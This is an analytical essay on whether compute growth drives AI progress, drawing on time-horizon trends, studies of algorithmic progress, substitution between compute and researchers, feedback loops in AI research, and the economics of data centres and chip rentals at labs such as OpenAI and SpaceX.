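Horizons grew faster in 2026 than the 2019–2025 trend implied. Early that year, Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend would lead to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On the 2019–2025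 trend, a 40-hour horizon would not have arrived until the second half of 2027.

Progress at higher reliability was also faster than expected. Professional forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in late May, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

Compute growth does not seem to explain the acceleration. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025. If its compute for training and experiments also quadrupled, the formula predicts that horizons would double about every six months. A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, which under the formula would require compute to grow about tenfold too. The mismatch had begun to show before the study appeared, when METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the doubling time was 131 days for models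 since 2023, compared with 197 days over the whole series.

One likely reason is that AI now does much of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal data and found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

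Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labour by perhaps 4 to 9 at first to double the overall pace of progress through AI labour alone. The multiplier is this large because researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to capability. She thinks the figure may now be around 10, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

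METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers more direct evidence that better models speed up research. In this small pilot, METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. The pilot tested a single, narrow task, but Whitfill and colleagues' main model can't account for a difference between assistants, because its only research input is compute for experiments.

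AI labour weakens the link between compute growth and progress in the study's equations. If effective labour grew tenfold in a year while compute grew 3.3 times, the version with labour implies that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and the study left inference out of its measure of compute. If a chip shortage limits how many of these systems a lab can run, extra compute could matter more than the equations suggest.

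Labs have also shifted their training heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in these areas, but progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Measurement error probably does not explain all of the acceleration. METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and human times for the newer set are mostly estimates. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are only a little harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks, so horizons can rise quickly through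 that range. That cannot explain growth in 2026, because the best models started the year with horizons of about five hours.

The measured horizons may also not reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons on the companies' own work. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Extra compute may therefore bring forward a benchmark result by several months without doing the same for the work people want done.

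Extra chips bring AI capabilities forward by less time when other causes of progress speed up. If doubling compute improves a model by the same amount as before, but other causes now produce that improvement in half the time, the time saved falls from 3.4–7 months to roughly 2–4. This doesn't apply if the extra chips also speed up those other causes, for example by running more AI researchers.

### Longer lead times

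The conversion to months assumes that compute keeps growing at a steady rate. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this growth would slow because larger projects take longer. It defined lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it, and estimated how lead time changes as a lab invests more in compute.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
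| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

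Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The estimated delay is five years because the waits accumulate, as Epoch AI expects investors to fund one stage, see how well the resulting model sells, and only then pay for the next. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The essay later implies a delay of 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year, or possibly 4 months.

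Building in 2026 did not follow this pattern. At 2.2 times a year, OpenAI's spending would have risen from about $13 billion in mid-2025 to $29 billion a year later, even with no delay, but it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The largest technology companies also had committed over $3 trillion in advance, rather than waiting for each round of results. Rivalry may help explain this, since companies that wait risk falling behind.

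Stargate, OpenAI's very large data centre programme, has already produced its first model, Astra, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Labs can avoid some lead times by renting data centres that other companies have finished, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

There are still signs that a slowdown could come later. Capex at the four largest spenders is on course to grow by about 80% in 2026, but it would grow by less than 40% in 2027 if it reaches $1 trillion, as Fitzgerald expects. Microsoft's disputed plan to go from 12 to 38 gigawatts by 2032 implies growth of only about 21% a year, although better chips will get more computing from each gigawatt. The argument also hasn't been tested against the longest lead times in Epoch AI's table, which apply to investments several times larger than what OpenAI spent in 2026.

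Slower growth in compute would make an existing lead last longer. If the stock of compute grew by a factor of only 2.2 a year, a lab with twice as much as a rival would be 10.5 months ahead instead of 7, and the rival would have to wait longer for the new data centres it needs to catch up.

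## Does more research compute speed up the discovery of better algorithms?

More research compute probably speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. That uncertainty is a major reason the previous section's estimate for the effect of doubling compute ranges from two to seven months.

Researchers invented many important ideas using few chips. But some of the most valuable ideas were far more useful to labs that could train large models, and a lab often can't tell whether an idea works at that scale without a test that uses a lot of compute.

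### Where the compute for developing models goes

Labs use most of their model-development compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D compute, which covers both research compute and final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
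|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's share may be higher because it can copy what already works at leading labs, but Z.ai could do the same, and its share is close to OpenAI's. One video model also makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs.

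The OpenAI figure is rough. Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. It then estimated the cost of each model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. Even if the final runs cost twice the estimate in total, they would account for only a fifth of R&D compute.

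The shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

If labs divide additional chips in the same way, most of the R&D compute the spending race adds will go to experiments and data rather than larger final training runs. How much the race speeds up AI therefore depends heavily on what those experiments achieve.

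### Why labs need large experiments

Labs test most ideas on small models first because this takes less compute, but the results can be misleading. One example concerns how to divide additional training compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, an approach now known as Chinchilla scaling. Researchers later traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments.

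Before a final run, labs do trial runs, which Epoch AI calls derisking runs, to test whether the planned methods work. Some methods are pointless on only a few chips. A technique called ZeRO, for example, spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, so its inventors needed a large cluster even though they ran very few calculations on it.

Large experiments can also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually starts poorly tuned, and it has to beat an older one that researchers have refined for years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if the new method's advantage grows with scale, a large experiment can reveal that advantage even when researchers have implemented the method badly. More compute can then partly make up for poorer judgement about which ideas to pursue.

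### How much past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language models trained with the algorithms of 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute to reach the same performance as those trained with the algorithms of 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

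The researchers first ran ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern system with an older version and measured how much more compute the system then needed. They tested a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The Transformer, invented in 2017, is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models.

The largest gain from any single component was 1.87-fold, which came from changing how and where the network rescales the numbers passed between its layers to keep them stable. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.

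These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates suggests that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for changes they could not easily test, such as better training data, raised their total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large as that total.

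The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes explained most of the gap. For each type, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a scaling law of the form:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is its training compute, and 1.9 is the error even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that depend on the type of model. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers gain more from additional compute.

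Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the lines to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives 77-fold.

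Most later improvements to the Transformer did not matter more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. The switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla scaling does matter more at large scale, although they calculated this from published formulas rather than testing it by experiment.

The table shows the reconstruction for the amount of compute used by notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each change's share is based on logarithms, or how many doublings of efficiency it contributed.

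| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole decade may have been only about 20-fold.

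Some of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was therefore one invention whose benefit grew as labs trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

The totals are much less certain than the general pattern. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, but the reconstruction extrapolates to models trained with more than ten thousand times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. Even the central estimate leaves a 6.5-fold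 gap, which better training data might explain.

The study also provides little direct evidence about recent progress. Every model in the 2019–2025 time-horizon trend is a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot have contributed to that trend. The finding applies to today's competition only if newer methods also work better at large scale.

Some algorithmic improvements probably do bring larger gains at larger scales. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a major source of recent progress, works poorly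 on small models. Nobody has yet measured how the benefits of this training change with scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to train ever-larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs. If chips became scarce, researchers could look for such methods, as some academic groups already do. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress less than the history suggests. The historical data can't settle this, because compute was growing throughout the period.

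### How much compute does it take to invent something?

Inventing the Transformer took far less compute than taking full advantage of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper required about 4 × 10^19 operations. The inventors ran them on a single eight-chip machine about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s.

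Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. A quarter of the innovations required negligible compute, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which their inventors could check without training a whole model.

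Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed if their compute had been capped. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's count gives each innovation equal weight, so blocking half of them could block more or less than half of the progress. The Transformer, which accounts for 72% of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, would have been possible under either cap.

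The compute used to develop new algorithms has grown quickly. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more chips, in which case the growth overstates how much new algorithms require.

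Even 1,000 H100s is very little for a frontier lab. If half of OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents were available for R&D at the end of 2025, it could have run more than 800 projects of that size at once. Leading labs can already run a typical published experiment, so additional chips let them test more ideas at the same time or test them closer to full scale.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms. They leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything closed labs kept secret. They also exclude improvements to the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

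### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Compute is unlikely to hold back algorithmic progress for long if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments more carefully. But if every new idea needs a large test, hiring more researchers will only make them wait longer for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. It is the percentage by which a lab increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab can make progress with plenty of one and little of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

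A standard formula for research effort, giving compute K and labour L equal weight, is:

effort = (½ · K^r + ½ · L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of labour and compute, then gets ten times as much labour with the same compute. The table shows how much its research effort increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with ten times the labour |
|---|---|
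| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much |
| 0 | no more |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the lab's research effort. The formula is symmetrical, so the same numbers apply to a lab that gets ten times the compute with no more researchers. But if AI systems make labour plentiful by doing more of the research, compute becomes the scarce input, and extra chips become especially valuable if the elasticity is low.

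*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which implies that researchers can substitute for compute quite easily.

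They then tried a second model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments become more expensive as the best models grow, even while the price of compute falls. With this model, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

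The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. In one check, a different way of calculating the price of compute reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

The second estimate has an even more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that each lab's was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, but the estimate was meant to show how labs changed that number as experiments became more expensive. The ratio comes from press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI's analysis of that year suggests that experiments and other research cost about nine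 times as much as final training runs.

If the second model were correct, a lab that doubled both its compute and the size of its final run could do only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The experiments would be larger, which might reveal improvements that were invisible at a smaller scale, but the lab couldn't test more ideas unless its research compute grew faster than the size of its final runs.

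### Could AI progress become self-sustaining?

A more capable AI model can help produce a better one in two ways. In the research loop, it helps researchers find better algorithms. In the revenue loop, it brings in more money, which buys more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong these loops must be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They describe each step by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. A self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster even without growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. For the research loop alone, with compute also fixed, the condition is:

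return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after accounting for the fact that ideas become harder to find. If the product is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

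Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. On this scale, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5.

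For the condition to hold, the remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

The actual effect has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would make the true effect smaller. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest models may have a larger effect.

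The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale to ten times a year for the whole process. Using 2.5 in their formula raises the threshold to about 18%, while using ten lowers it to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a less definite conclusion about the research loop. In the paper's model, AI must both learn to do a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less compute. If only the first happens, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. If only the second happens, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

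Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over research tasks more than fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, with a score of 3.45 where the minimum is 1. Efficiency scores 1.07, just above the minimum. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations covering the range of published evidence, although Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. The model also leaves out the compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

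OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. But the returns from spending more on such tools may diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to make a small model train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas human researchers kept finding improvements as spending on them increased. The evidence on the agents comes from a single run on one task.

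### When revenue buys more compute

Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loop out of their 15% threshold, partly because they expect it to work more slowly, since building data centres takes much longer than changing an algorithm. But in their full model its strength adds to that of the research loop, so the two together could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if neither could alone.

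Their numbers give a rough idea of how strong the revenue loop would have to be. With an effect of 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of a little under 0.6, so the revenue loop would have to supply the remaining 0.4 or so. If we count only the benefit of more training compute, this would happen if each additional index point led a lab to increase its compute budget by 6 or 7%.

Labs' budgets have been growing at least that fast. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The index took more than a year to rise by the 16 points in the earlier comparison, so a budget that tripled every year would have grown by at least 7% for each point the index rose.

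This does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The labs have paid for much of their compute with investors' money, which depends on expectations as well as on what current models earn. Nobody knows how much of the growth in their budgets is a response to better models. The revenue loop also needs models that customers find useful, whereas the research loop could run on narrower skills such as programming.

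The calculation also assumes that labs can buy more chips without raising chip prices. When supply is tight, this is not true for the industry as a whole. The revenue loop is then weaker for the industry than for a single lab, because some of the new revenue only moves chips from one frontier lab to another.

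## Once data centres are built, do they push labs to train larger models?

Finished data centres allow labs to train larger models, but there is little evidence that they push labs into training runs they would not otherwise want. A company that has already paid for its chips can train a model for little more than the price of electricity, but only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. That was rarely the case in 2025 and 2026, when labs were short of compute and one company with spare chips rented them to its rivals for billions of dollars.

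### What the claim says

Most of the money for AI compute goes into buying chips and constructing buildings. Once a company has spent it, the next large training run looks cheap, so the company may do a run it would have turned down at full price, or make a planned run larger. Finished data centres push labs to train larger models only if they change these decisions. Showing that companies with big data centres train big models wouldn't establish this, because they may have built the data centres in order to train those models.

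The pressure could come from low running costs, fixed contracts or managers' wish to justify past spending.

For companies that own their chips, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, another month of training costs little beyond electricity and some maintenance.

Some labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent computing capacity. If a lab has a fixed contract, it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so a training run on that capacity adds nothing to what it owes.

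Managers' wish to justify past spending can push labs to train larger models, though it doesn't change what a training run costs. An executive who has persuaded a board to spend $20 billion on a cluster will not want to report that half of it is switched off. A record-breaking model would make the purchase look wise, even if the training run was poor value.

### What a run costs when the chips are already there

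The main objection is that the money already spent is a sunk cost, so only the opportunity cost should matter. A company that trains on chips it could rent out gives up the rent.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and is considering a 90-day training run, which would take 216 million chip-hours. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 60% of the number used to train xAI's Grok 4.

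An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the company could earn about $590 million by renting out the chips instead of training on them. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the run costs only the electricity, which is about $24 million at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

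The same run is therefore about 24 times as expensive when the company could otherwise rent out all the chip-hours. The table also shows two cases in between, where the company could rent out only some of them.

| Share of chip-hours the company could rent out | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| 100% | $592 million |
| 50% | $308 million |
| 10% | $81 million |
| None | $24 million |

Idle chips change the decision only for runs worth between $24 million and $592 million to the company. It would go ahead with a run worth $1 billion even if tenants were waiting to rent the chips, and it should not use even idle chips for a run worth $10 million.

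Idle chips also make larger runs more attractive. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute is worth the same amount to the company, so that the value of a run is B·ln(C), where C is the compute it uses and B is a constant. If compute costs p per unit, profit is highest when C = B/p. Cutting p to 1/24 of its value would make the most profitable run 24 times as large. Few companies have that many idle chips, so the company would probably use every one it had, and the size of the cluster would determine the size of the run. In this situation, having built the data centres does push the company to train a larger model.

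Chips are unlikely to sit idle. Even if no one else rents them, a lab can use them to serve its own customers or to run experiments, which already take up far more of its research compute than final training runs do. Chips have no opportunity cost only when these uses have run out, which could happen in a glut or during a gap of a few weeks that is too short to rent out.

The same reasoning applies to labs that rent chips on fixed contracts. A lab that has signed for 100,000 chips at $2.74 an hour each owes $590 million for the 90 days whether or not it uses them. The additional cost of the run is therefore whatever the lab could have earned by subletting the chips or using them for something else. If it can do neither, the additional cost is zero.

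The $590 million is a rough price. At that week's median advertised rate of $3.53, it would be about $760 million, but a company that offered 100,000 chips at once might have to accept less.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that capacity does not determine the size of training runs. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation.

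The reason was a change in how labs train models. They first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it by having it practise particular skills. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found post-training methods that taught models to reason at length, and with these a model needed only about a tenth of the pre-training to perform equally well. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

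OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Competition probably made GPT-5's training run smaller, because a larger one would have taken too long.

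OpenAI still had uses for the extra chips. Its spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

GPT-5 is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a larger stock of compute automatically leads to larger training runs. It is weaker evidence on whether idle chips push labs to train larger models, because OpenAI had almost none.

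### Why SpaceX rented out its chips

SpaceX is a better test because it did have spare chips. Its AI business, formerly xAI, built the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres to train and run its Grok models. In its *S-1/A*, a filing for its 2026 share offering, SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. It also said it had agreed in May to rent Anthropic about 325,000 chips across the two sites for $1.25 billion a month.

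Weeks later, SpaceX agreed to rent Google about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). The two sites held about 770,000 chips in mid-2026, by Wccftech's count. The two contracts cover the equivalent of more than half that number, although SpaceX has been adding capacity since.

These contracts show how high the opportunity cost can be. Anthropic's fee works out at about $5.30 per chip-hour and Google's at about $11.50, both well above the H100 index. The fees also cover ordinary processors and other equipment, and many of the chips are newer than the H100. An analyst at Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can also charge a premium because customers need the capacity immediately. At Anthropic's rate, SpaceX would lose about $1.1 billion in rent if it took back 100,000 chips for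 a 90-day training run.

One explanation is that SpaceX was getting rid of chips it couldn't use well. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus 1's mix of chip generations was poorly suited to training Grok. This can't be the whole explanation, because part of Anthropic's capacity is at Colossus 2. SpaceX also agreed to rent some of that site's newest chips to Reflection, another AI developer, for $150 million a month.

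After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the capacity itself, according to the filing. But on its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it had just signed contracts to rent out more capacity, worth another $6.7 billion over six months starting in October. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year.

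SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. Rentals and the purchase of the programming tool Cursor both contributed to the rise (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). The revenue was still less than half of the AI business's $16.44 billion in capex in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

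A company can justify past spending on data centres at least as well by renting out the chips as by training a large model. If managers' pride drove training runs, one would expect to see it at SpaceX. Elon Musk had promised that Grok 5 would be the world's smartest AI by every measure. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had called Anthropic "evil" only three months before renting chips to it. But analysts were pressing SpaceX to explain its $1.8 trillion valuation, and it stood to receive about $26 billion a year from its contracts with Anthropic and Google, using equipment it mostly already had.

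SpaceX may have been unusually willing to rent out its chips because Grok lagged behind its rivals in both capability and revenue. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate, and it had to limit how much customers could use its models. The chips therefore went from a lab that could earn relatively little with them to one that could not meet demand, as one would expect if companies consider opportunity cost. Meta, whose models were also behind, was reportedly in talks in July to lease capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

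Rental contracts can leave the owner with less compute for its own models. If SpaceX failed to deliver the chips Google was renting by the end of September, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period or pay only for the chips it received, according to Virginia Business. Such a deadline gives the owner a reason to supply its customer before its own researchers.

### Did new data centres determine any training runs in 2026?

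OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 are the best candidates for data centres that pushed labs to train larger models, because each company used its new site to train a new generation of models.

In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at Abilene, the first site of its Stargate programme, the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model, includes the remark. Stargate's first model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. A year earlier, Epoch AI had predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because easy gains from post-training were running out and many new chips were on the way.

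Abilene may well have affected when OpenAI could start the run, and perhaps how large it could be. OpenAI doesn't usually disclose training compute, so outsiders can't easily check the size. But the company didn't start the run to use up spare chips. In April it said it was giving up Sora, its video generator, because it needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of AI systems.

Colossus 2 offers the most suggestive evidence that a cluster influenced the size of a model. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 新智元, Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceX was training seven models there at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The smaller of these two is twice the size of the model behind Grok 4. SpaceX is very unlikely to have planned a model with 10 trillion parameters without a very large cluster.

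However, the order of events doesn't show that the cluster came first in Musk's thinking. He had described the 6-trillion-parameter model in November 2025, and a company that wants to train such a model has to build a place to do it. SpaceX was also renting out chips at the same site and could probably have found tenants for the ones it kept, which suggests it thought the Grok runs were worth more than the rent. It also chose to train seven models at once rather than use the whole site for the largest run possible.

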